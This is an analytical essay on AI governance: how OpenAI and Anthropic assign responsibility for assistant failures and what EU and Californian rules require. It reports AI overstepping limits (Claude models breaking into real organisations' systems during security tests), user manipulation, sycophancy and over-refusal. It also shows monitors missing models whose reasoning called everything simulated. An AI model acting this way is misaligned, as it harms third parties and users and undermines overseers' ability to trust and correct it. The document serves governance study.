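OpenAI's examples of harmful manipulation are all coordinated campaigns, in which a person uses the model against other people. The governance framework's phrase for it, "strategic distortion of human behavior", could also describe an assistant that exploits a user's loneliness to keep him talking, but in that case nobody is misusing the model and the person harmed is the customer.

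Two of the three measures OpenAI relied on for persuasion in 2025 are therefore a poor fit for handling manipulation by the model itself. Its limits on campaigning apply to users, and its misuse investigators look for people running influence operations. Only the Model Spec governs the model's own behavior. It gives staff a standard for judging manipulative replies, but someone still has to look for those replies and retrain the model.

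After release, a team might well see the problem. In its update for the Paris summit in February 2025, OpenAI described platform safety teams that monitor both the model's behavior and its users', and pass what they learn to an "upstream safety team". The governance framework also describes the company's incident response plan, under which support tickets can reveal a possible safety incident. The support desk could in theory pass the sister's letter to an investigator that way. But somebody first has to decide that a brother quitting his job after too much praise counts as an incident, and OpenAI hasn't published the plan's criteria.

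The people who can retrain the model work in post-training, but it is less certain whether anyone would stop a release. OpenAI promised in May 2025 to treat deception and personality problems as possible grounds for blocking a launch, which would cover some manipulation. Under the Preparedness Framework, however, a model's skill at manipulating its user can't stop a launch by itself. OpenAI also doesn't name anyone who would be accountable afterwards.

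Several safeguards partly protect the user in such a case. The tests for sycophancy and emotional reliance cover some manipulative behavior, and the Spec and the monitoring cover more. The main gap seems to be that nobody is responsible for noticing a manipulative habit that all of these miss. This is an inference from published documents, and OpenAI may have assigned the responsibility internally without disclosing it.

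OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release makes sense for influence operations, which investigators can recognize from groups of accounts and public posts. It protects users less well from a manipulative model, because the only human witness is the person being manipulated, who may be delighted with the model. Monitoring may catch harms that tests miss, since heavy emotional use is rare and a test may not reproduce what develops over months, but it can only find them once they have begun.

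Testing beforehand is also more practical than OpenAI's framework implies. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) ran 24 models from nine developers through 904 scenarios, many with several rounds of conversation. The largest category, with 239 scenarios, covered manipulation of the user, including emotional exploitation and putting commercial interests ahead of the person. In a scenario about sycophancy, a user with a flawed business plan claims experience at a startup accelerator, and the model has to stand by its criticism. Participants rated a sample of 100 scenarios 4.1 out of 5 for realism.

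Across all categories, OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 64% of the scenarios and the later GPT-5.2 passed 87%. Another model graded the replies, and its scores correlated well with those of human raters (0.84), but the grader and the humans seldom picked the same reasons for marking a reply down. A test like this is good enough for comparing two release candidates, but much less useful for helping engineers decide what to fix.

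### Claude models that left their tests

The sister's brother was talking to a finished product. But between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that several Claude models had done harm during security tests, the earliest in January. It was even less clear which team should have prevented that harm.

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and soon found three incidents in which a Claude model had entered the real systems of an outside organization. The two organizations that Anthropic reached had not noticed. All three incidents occurred in exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company, in which the model had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left it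 with access.

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. (A harness is the software that runs a test.) On that view, the owners were whoever set up the exercises at Anthropic and Irregular.

This explanation did not fit an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported soon afterward, on August 4. In one of the institute's own tests, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this happened in 9 of 43 runs, and the institute had deliberately switched on internet access, so a faulty connection could not have been the cause.

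In September, Anthropic revised its diagnosis in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which also disclosed a fourth incident. The company regretted relying so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now thought the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and used biased reasoning to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, the model still took offensive actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

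Anthropic published the July account as a company announcement and the September one as alignment research. It isn't public who did the first analysis, but the label mattered because an operational failure calls for a better-sealed test, while an alignment failure calls for changes in training. So whoever writes the first diagnosis can decide, perhaps without meaning to, which team has to act.

Three groups could each have prevented the incidents:

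- Evaluation staff were closest to the open connection. Anthropic admitted that it and Irregular could both have checked for internet access beforehand and reviewed the records more thoroughly. Neither knew the connection was there.
- Security staff had led a company-wide effort since April to strengthen Anthropic's defenses, with help from about 150 engineers borrowed from product teams. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that work missed evaluations, especially those run by outsiders.
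- Alignment staff audited the models before release, and the audits gave no warning of misconduct this severe. They had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no solution within its permitted limits. Nor had Anthropic been tracking biased reasoning closely.

Each group had some reason to rely on the others, because either a sealed test or a careful model would have prevented damage through the open connection. Anthropic describes the work these groups did but not their formal duties, so assigning responsibility here is partly inference. But it looks clear that several teams each held part of a fix that none of them had to complete. The problem with biased reasoning was simpler, because hardly anyone was measuring it.

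### The version that employees preferred

The September assessment also describes a training decision that resembles OpenAI's choice of HH. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. It trained the first on early versions of exercises in which a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible and the model earns a reward only by accepting this and stopping. Staff weren't sure the exercises were good, and had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Anthropic left the exercises out of the second version's training, which also penalized unnecessary clarifying questions.

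The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable. Anthropic chose it, expecting customers to agree.

Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving out the exercises was a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers resumed training from an intermediate checkpoint with a wider set of alignment exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning in simulated scenarios, compared with about 4.1 for the released version.

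Despite a sign that something was wrong, both companies chose a version that people liked using. But experienced testers had told OpenAI's managers that HH felt off, whereas Anthropic had seen a small drop in a score, which could easily have been noise, so it would be unfair to treat the decisions as equally bad. Anthropic has promised not to accept this kind of compromise in more powerful models, but it doesn't identify who made the choice or who would have to refuse next time.

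### What Anthropic assigned afterwards

Anthropic stopped all its security evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious records. Before resuming them, it installed software that watches for a model probing its test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks while it built a similar monitor for them.

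Outside testers who work with unreleased models under reduced safeguards must now commit to keeping the test off the internet by default and verifying this before every evaluation. They must also tell the model what is off limits, confirm that the task is solvable, and run a live monitor that can involve a person. These requirements settle much of what Anthropic and Irregular had left unclear between them, because a specific organization must now perform each check.

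On the alignment side, Anthropic added the missing kind of exercise to its tests before release and expanded the training that teaches models to stop. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know how worrying the 30% is.

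Anthropic tested whether an existing monitor, which reviews records after the event, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning described everything as a simulation. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half. The new live monitors caught the behavior reliably.

Anthropic also brought in METR for an initial eight weeks, with permission for employees to share confidential information. OpenAI got outsiders' findings published a little faster. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that two independent firms released their own technical reports alongside the company's on August 26.

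In July, Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone. That was generous to Irregular, and it makes clear which company must act. In its published changes, Anthropic assigns tasks within the company much more clearly than responsibility for the whole problem. It doesn't identify a person who must make sure that the sealed tests, the monitors and the training are enough together.

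The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, not as four separate model failures, because the same company built all four exercises. This reading has some merit, since one vendor's mistake can reach several developers at once. But a better vendor would have prevented the four incidents without making the model any more careful. Mythos 5 also misbehaved in the British test, which had a different organizer and intentional internet access.

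### Eight failures and their likely owners

The table applies the same questions to eight kinds of assistant misbehavior, mostly at OpenAI, which has published more about its teams and had more staff talk to reporters. "Inferred" marks an owner worked out from job listings and team descriptions, not from a company statement that the team is responsible for the failure.

| Failure | Likely owner | Missing element | Strength of the evidence |
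|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Post-training, which absorbed Model Behavior (inferred) | In April 2025, a release test and the power to hold a launch; now, a public pass mark | Strong for 2025, since the company and its staff agree on the main facts; weaker for today |
| Emotional dependence | Shared among safety research, Model Policy and post-training (inferred) | A score that obliges someone to act | Strong that scores fell and OpenAI released the models anyway; moderate on who owns the problem |
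| False statements | Post-training, with Alignment Science working on honesty (inferred) | A public threshold; in spring 2025 most of these tests only tracked progress | Moderate, from the company's own account |
| Over-refusal, or declining harmless requests | Whoever trains the model to follow the Model Spec (inferred) | One person who weighs caution against usefulness | Weak, mostly inference |
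| Political slant | Post-training for the model's own answers; enforcement teams for campaigns (inferred) | A known result that would stop a release | Weak, mostly inference |
| Manipulation of the user | None that OpenAI has identified | Risk levels, a limit before release and a named person | Moderate, from OpenAI's frameworks; an internal owner may exist |
| Unauthorized agent actions | At Anthropic, alignment staff for the model, evaluation and security staff for its surroundings (inferred) | Before July 2026, a duty to check that the parts worked together | Strong on the events; moderate on who owned them |
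| Bias against groups of people | Responsible-AI reviewers; at OpenAI, perhaps Trustworthy AI (inferred) | Authority to change the model or delay it | Moderate for the industry, from interviews; weak for OpenAI |

OpenAI's most formal safety process, the Preparedness Framework, has never covered false statements or bias. In 2023 the company listed work on both as part of its wider approach to safety, separate from the framework. The 2025 version mentions preventing bias as something the company continues to study. A researcher can study a fault for years without having to correct it, and the interviews with ethics staff suggest that this is common across the industry.

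Over-refusal is unusual because safety work can cause it. A safety team that trains a model to be careful will see fewer harmful answers and may never hear from the nurse who couldn't get a clear answer about a drug dose. When OpenAI introduced the February 2025 Model Spec, it committed to letting people explore and debate ideas without arbitrary restrictions, so needless refusals breach its own specification. The people who write refusal rules for dangerous subjects can easily work in a different department from those who hear that the product is annoying, and each department will have good evidence for its side.

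A specification doesn't always resolve the conflict. Researchers writing on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* put more than 300,000 queries to models from four developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to test how the models trade one value against another. They found thousands of cases in which a specification contradicted itself or was open to different interpretations. In those cases, whoever grades the training examples makes the decision, probably without anyone having chosen them to do so.

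Responsibility for political slant, as for persuasion, depends on whether the slant comes from users or from the model. An enforcement team can ban a campaign that uses ChatGPT to produce propaganda, but it can't do much about a model that gives everybody subtly one-sided answers. The Model Behavior team worked on political bias before it joined post-training, so it probably still has the skill to fix the problem.

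### Other explanations

These failures may have causes other than missing owners. The ownership explanation can also become too easy to defend, because one can say of any persistent fault that nobody truly owned it. It is useful only if it accounts for cases that simpler explanations don't.

Commercial pressure is the simplest explanation. It accounts well for HH, which brought users back more often, and for Microsoft's hurry to ship OpenAI's models. An executive who wants a launch badly enough can overrule any team, however clearly the company has assigned responsibility. But if pressure were the only cause, faults should survive mainly where they help sell the product. Anthropic gained nothing from an open internet connection in a test, nor did OpenAI from a model that kept bringing up goblins. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra despite strong commercial reasons to release it. Pressure seems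 to decide what happens once a warning reaches senior executives, but it is less useful for explaining why so many warnings never reach them.

Companies may also have been unable to measure the faults. For Mythos 5, this is probably a better explanation than a missing owner. If one person at Anthropic had held full authority over the model's conduct, that person would have seen the same small drop within the normal range, the same doubtful exercises and a version that colleagues much preferred, and might well have made the same choice.

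Sycophancy at OpenAI was different because a test for it was already possible. Anthropic's researchers had one when they reported in 2023 that training on human feedback probably contributed to the problem. OpenAI could have built its own before April 2025, but apparently no one was required to. A company can lack a measurement because the science is hard or because no one was responsible for getting it, and outsiders can't tell which until they check what was already possible.

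The ownership explanation fits least well where somebody was in charge. Anthropic's training environments, the simulated tasks in which its models earn rewards, had named owners. In April 2026, the company froze changes to these environments for about a month, asked the owners to test and repair them, and required every repaired one to pass a new review. It found problems in more than 10% of those in use. Some flawed environments still got through, and in some cases human reviewers dismissed a correct warning as a false alarm.

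These people owned the environments and not the behavior that a model learned in them, much as the person who maintains a self-harm classifier is a control owner and not a risk owner. But Anthropic's own account points to the more ordinary problem that, by spring 2026, it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, so their owners had too much to check and were bound to miss things.

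No one way of dividing teams seems to protect a company, either. The Decoder reported that METR has documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. Those companies presumably include Google, whose staff said in 2024 that alignment research and product safety were under one leader. The count doesn't show whether some structures lead to fewer or milder incidents, because companies differ in how many agents they run and how hard they look for misbehavior.

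Petrova and Burden's results also cast doubt on whether separate owners make most of the difference. If they did, one might expect each developer to do well on the faults it had assigned to an owner and poorly on the ones it had neglected. But models that did well in one category, such as honesty, tended to do well in others, such as resisting manipulation. This suggests that a developer's general skill and investment in training matter a lot.

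It doesn't rule out a smaller effect of ownership, since even the best models had gaps in particular categories. The benchmark also tests every model on the same short scenarios, so it can't reveal much about a fault that appears only after weeks of conversation or in a badly configured test. Raine's messages and the Claude incidents went unnoticed under those conditions.

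## Ways to keep an owner when teams are divided

A weekly count of the flags on Adam Raine's account would have shown that they were rising, but someone would still have had to read the count and act on it. A company can make someone responsible for this without merging its teams. Most of the procedures for doing so come from banking and other regulated industries, and there is less evidence that they work than their popularity suggests.

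### A named owner for each failure

A company can list the kinds of misbehavior it worries about and name one person as the owner of each. The owner has the authority to change the training or the product, and reports to senior management on that misbehavior at fixed intervals. If the owner leaves, the chief executive takes over until someone else accepts the role.

The named owner should probably be someone who runs the work that creates the risk. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, gives final responsibility to the executives in charge of research or product development and makes managers below them responsible for individual products. He advises against splitting final responsibility between executives because that can dilute it. At OpenAI, this would make the head of post-training the owner of the assistant's flattery. That makes sense because the post-training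 team controls the rewards, but this person's success also depends on shipping models that people like. The owner therefore needs an independent reviewer.

Departments may not volunteer for the job. Some of the professionals McCormack and colleagues interviewed said that departments did not want to be responsible for AI compliance and thought another department should do it. Those departments saw compliance as paperwork that distracted them from their real goals.

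A list of names also achieves little without staff and rules to support it. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). xAI scored 75% for clearly defined risk owners, compared with 25% for Anthropic, 10% each for OpenAI and Meta, and 0% for Google DeepMind. But xAI scored only 10% for its rules on whether to go ahead with a model. A year later, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

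Experiments on teams of AI agents, rather than company departments, offer some support for a single responsible lead. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents met business goals better than single agents but kept less closely to ethical guidelines. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why by having either one Claude agent or a team of a manager and eight coders write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, on a budget too small to catch nearly every case. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the lone agent's. Teams were less likely to test the whole system, notice harm and try to fix it, and across five models these behaviors accounted for 84% of the gap.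 They explained less of the gap on a news-recommendation task. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. Combining a written safety document with a safety lead who could change any part of the code worked best. A human safety lead might do worse, because agents have no careers or bonuses to protect.

### Tests that can stop a launch

For each failure on its list, a company needs a fixed set of test conversations, a rule for grading the replies, a minimum score for release and a named person who can waive that minimum. OpenAI promised in 2025 to let personality problems block a launch, but it did not publish a minimum score or name the person who could waive it. A company should set the minimum before anyone knows how the new model scored, because afterwards a manager can find reasons to accept a score that falls just short.

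In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that most of the 12 companies they studied left themselves discretion over big steps such as pausing development, using phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". It was also unclear who made the final decision or held a veto.

A fixed score is hard to defend while the test keeps changing, as OpenAI's test for emotional reliance did in late 2025. The company could instead run the old and new models on the same version of the test and require a signed decision whenever the new one is clearly worse. GPT-5.1 Instant would have required such a decision because it did worse on emotional reliance than the model it replaced. OpenAI might still have released it, perhaps for good reasons, but one person would have had to put those reasons in writing.

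Blocking tests take time, and they can distort training. A team that must reduce harmful answers can do so by making the model refuse more often, so each test for harmful answers needs a second test that counts needless refusals. Engineers may also train the model to pass the specific conversations in the test, so somebody has to replace those conversations regularly.

The best evidence for tests that can block a launch is that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short in alignment tests, whereas no comparable test had blocked HH. But two launch decisions at one company are weak evidence, especially since GPT-6.1 was easier to stop.

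### One process for incidents

Some failures will get past any test. For each one, the company should open a single case under one coordinator, whether the problem was first noticed by a classifier, a reporter or a user's family. The coordinator finds out what happened, assigns each repair to a named person with a date, and keeps the case open until someone has shown that the repairs worked. Keeping the case open matters most when the diagnosis changes. Anthropic first described its models' break-ins as mainly an operational failure and only later as a failure of alignment. A coordinator could have kept both operational and alignment repairs open from the beginning.

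OpenAI has many of these procedures. Under its May 2026 Frontier Governance Framework, automated monitors, employees, users, regulators and the press can all alert the company to a possible incident. Staff judge its severity, response teams look for the root cause, and the company then works on longer-term solutions. But OpenAI commits only to holding a retrospective "if needed" to record lessons and deal with unfinished tasks, so the step most likely to catch forgotten follow-up work is optional.

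Volume is the main difficulty. OpenAI estimates that more than a million people a week show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, and no company could open a case for each. It could open one for each pattern and attach individual complaints as evidence. Support staff would then need training and a short list of things to look for, so that they recognize that a letter about a brother who quit his job belongs with twenty others about the assistant's praise. The argument for a single process is based on cases like these, because there is little direct evidence comparing developers with and without one.

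### The three lines model

Banks and many other companies use the three lines model to check on owners. The first line is the people who make and sell the product and also manage its risks. The second is a risk office that helps them and challenges their decisions. The third is internal audit, which is independent of management, examines everyone else's work and reports to the board.

Schuett argues that this arrangement could reveal gaps that AI developers miss. He says a gap can arise because nobody is responsible for a risk, because two teams each assume the other is handling it, or because the responsible person lacks the expertise, information or time. He proposes that a chief risk officer lead the risk office. He advises against giving its work to existing safety, ethics or policy teams, since they rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk.

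That advice is only partly convincing for assistant misbehavior. Critics of the model complain that risk offices often lack the skills to challenge the people they oversee. A former bank risk manager, for example, would struggle to argue with an engineer about reward models. A developer could move a few alignment researchers into the risk office and have someone outside research decide their pay and promotions.

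In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said that their organization followed the model. But Schuett found no high-quality study showing that it reduces risk. The nearest evidence concerns only internal audit and comes from a small sample reporting impressions. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of units without an audit.

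Schuett quotes another criticism of the model, that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". On this view, the model creates the problem of many hands, which it was meant to solve. The danger is smaller if the company makes clear that the research or product executive still owns the failure, and that the risk office and the auditors only check that executive's work.

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) suggest that auditors at an AI developer could examine the models, the systems around them, such as monitoring and access controls, or the way the company makes decisions. Audits of models reveal the most about dangerous abilities, but they need scarce specialists, delay releases and go out of date quickly. Audits of decision-making cost less, cause little delay and stay valid for longer.

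An audit of decision-making would be enough to find a missing owner. An auditor could pick one misbehavior, such as sycophancy, ask several people who owns it, look up the latest test score and check what the owner did in response. If people name different owners, the auditor can report that to the board.

Deciding how often to audit is harder. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers release a major model about every 110 days, so an auditor who came once a year would examine roughly one release in three. They discuss quarterly and rapid reviews as alternatives, but these would cause more disruption. Auditors also need confidential information to do good work, and every extra person with access makes a leak more likely.

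Internal auditors can fail too. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, warns that senior managers can capture them and that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognize bad practice. Hiring an outside firm doesn't remove the problem, since some of McCormack and colleagues' interviewees described auditors who discussed their findings with the company before writing an official report. The assessors now embedded at OpenAI have a narrower job than auditing the whole company for its board.

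### A record when a team closes

Before a company dissolves a team, it can ask the members to record each failure they watch for, the tests for it, the latest results, any warnings that nobody has acted on and the colleagues who helped. A named person then signs to take responsibility for each item or explains in writing why the company is dropping it. Three months later, someone outside the receiving team checks whether the work is continuing.

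The sign-off would have been useful when Google moved its Responsible Innovation team and when OpenAI split up AGI Readiness. At Microsoft, a signed list would have shown which of the ethics and society team's responsibilities the product teams had accepted, and whether anyone had agreed to keep looking for harms that no rule covered.

Writing the record might take a team a week or two. Departing staff may be angry or already gone, so a company should keep the record up to date while the team still exists. The later check matters because a new owner can sign for twelve items and work on only three. The case for handover records rests mostly on common sense, since none of the research on ethics teams discussed so far tested them.

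OpenAI's governance framework lists the Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it. Since the disputed changes to the Preparedness team that summer, outsiders can't tell who, if anyone, uses that power, but such a record could show them.

### What European and Californian law require

The European Union has the more detailed rules on responsibility. Its AI Act places duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code gives them one way to show that they comply. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

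Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) commit to defining who oversees large-scale or "systemic" risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the owners, and who gives the board independent assurance. Under the Code, a company is presumed to have done this properly if it follows a version of the three lines model in which a head of research or product owns the risk and managers below own parts of it. At least one senior executive with no responsibility for research or product development, such as a chief risk officer, monitors their work.

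This last condition is directly relevant to the reorganizations of 2026. Mia Glaese's title at OpenAI, vice president of research and safety, combines the two responsibilities that the Code is meant to keep apart. OpenAI may have given the monitoring job to someone else or satisfied the Code in another way, since the presumption describes only one acceptable arrangement.

Signatories also agree that senior management will check whether the people responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing power. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team computing power but, by several accounts, nobody made sure the team received it.

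The Code always covers four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale hacking, and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Companies must also look for others, and should draw on the Code's examples, which include public mental health and discrimination. Emotional dependence on assistants affects enough people to be worth considering. But a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and a company could point out that people already depended on much weaker chatbots in 2020.

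The Code sets a far lower threshold for reporting incidents. A signatory must report a death within 10 days of learning that its model was involved and establishing, or suspecting "with reasonable likelihood", that the model contributed. For serious harm to someone's mental health, it has 15 days. The final report must analyze the model's outputs and the factors behind them, so somebody has to investigate the model's conduct as well as the user's. But the company makes the first judgment about cause. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death, and a company that took the same view of a death in Europe might decide it had nothing to report.

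California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries it out, but the law doesn't require an owner for each risk. A company that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for the businesses involved.

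SB 53 covers a risk only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping human control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision. If a chatbot contributed to a hundred suicides, each in a separate conversation, the harm would not meet these conditions. Ordinary flattery, false statements, needless refusals, political slant and bias are even further from meeting them.

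With each new frontier model, a developer must publish a way for people to contact the company. This modest provision might help the man's sister by giving her an address for her letter, but it doesn't require anyone to act on the letter.

### What OpenAI's framework assigns

The section on responsibility in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is less than a page long. It assigns duties to legal entities and a board, mentions legal and compliance reviews in general terms, and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for how the company decides on releases.

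| Responsibility in the EU Code | Who might hold it under the Code | Whom OpenAI identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee | The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited |
| Ownership | A head of research or product, with managers below | No owner for each risk; under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate decides on releases |
| Support and monitoring | A senior executive outside research and product | No such executive; the Safety Advisory Group reviews models |
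| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar | No auditor; OpenAI promises an assessment of the framework at least once a year |

The public document is a summary, so the version OpenAI keeps for regulators may fill in the gaps. The Preparedness Framework doesn't fill them for everyday misbehavior, because it covers only the most serious dangers. An employee could read both the summary and the framework without learning who owns sycophancy.

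### How outside raters score governance

Two groups have compared developers' safety arrangements, and both found governance weak. Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the 12 companies' published frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

The median score for risk governance was 20%, but a company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 75%, the largest such gap in any part of the assessment. Companies could apparently improve a great deal by using practices that already exist. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic documented a post resembling an executive risk officer. Anthropic may deserve somewhat less credit than this suggests, because in 2024 it gave the post to its chief science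 officer, who would not have met the Code's condition of independence.

SaferAI gives companies credit for what they write down, which may differ from what they do. A company would score well for an excellent document even if nobody read it, and good habits would not make up for a vague one.

The Future of Life Institute uses broader evidence. For its July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using a survey of the companies and material published up to June 3. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

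| Company | Overall | Governance and accountability | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Three of the governance grade's four indicators concern whistleblowing, and the fourth covers a company's structure and mandate. The institute assesses how companies govern risk in a separate category, safety frameworks, where it is one of four indicators. Anthropic's B for governance is therefore mostly a good mark for protecting employees who speak up. That protection is valuable, but it doesn't show that anyone owns a given failure.

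The written comments are more useful. The institute recommends that OpenAI stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group. It could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind can halt a release independently of the executives. Both criticisms concern catastrophic risks, so a company could fix everything the raters complain about and still have nobody responsible for an assistant that worsens people's loneliness.

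### Emotional dependence, from detection to retraining

Suppose a company like OpenAI releases an update, and the share of weekly users who show heightened attachment to the assistant rises from 0.15% to 0.20%. With 800 million users, that would be another 400,000 people. The company could assign the work like this:

| Step | Responsible role | What that person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Head of integrity | Report the share every week, along with related complaints from the support desk |
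| Triage | Incident coordinator | Open one case within two days and keep it until the end |
| Diagnosis | Alignment research lead | Find out whether the update caused the rise, and reproduce the behavior in test conversations |
| Standard | Model policy lead | Work with clinicians to define which replies encourage dependence |
| Decision | Head of post-training, the owner | Choose a remedy and a date, and answer for the result |
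| Retraining | Reward-model lead | Change the examples and rewards, and check for new faults such as coldness |
| Release test | Chief risk officer | Compare the old and new models, and block the release if the new one fails |
| Follow-up | Head of integrity | Measure the share again after 30 and 90 days |

Many people work on the case, but only the head of post-training owns the failure. If the clinicians are slow or the test is poor, the owner has to take the problem to the chief executive and get it fixed. The chief executive can overrule the risk officer's block, but only in writing and with a copy to the board. Once a year, an internal auditor picks a few closed cases and checks whether each person did what the table requires.

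The teams would probably argue first about the diagnosis. Estimates of such rare conversations are fragile, so the extra 400,000 people might only reflect a new classifier. The research lead should rerun the old classifier on conversations from before and after the update. If the rise remains, the head of post-training should be able to order a return to the previous model, without a meeting, while the work continues.

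Retraining would cause the next dispute. Users who enjoyed the warmer assistant may complain, as many did when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, and the product team will have figures showing that these users return less often. The head of post-training may be tempted to settle for a smaller change. The risk officer can apply the limit that both of them accepted before the update existed, without having to win an argument about whether warmth is good for people.

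The follow-up matters because a release test measures what the assistant writes, and nobody has established that better replies make people less dependent months later. If the share is still 0.20% after 90 days, the coordinator keeps the case open. The head of post-training then has to tell the chief executive why the retraining didn't work and what the company will try next.
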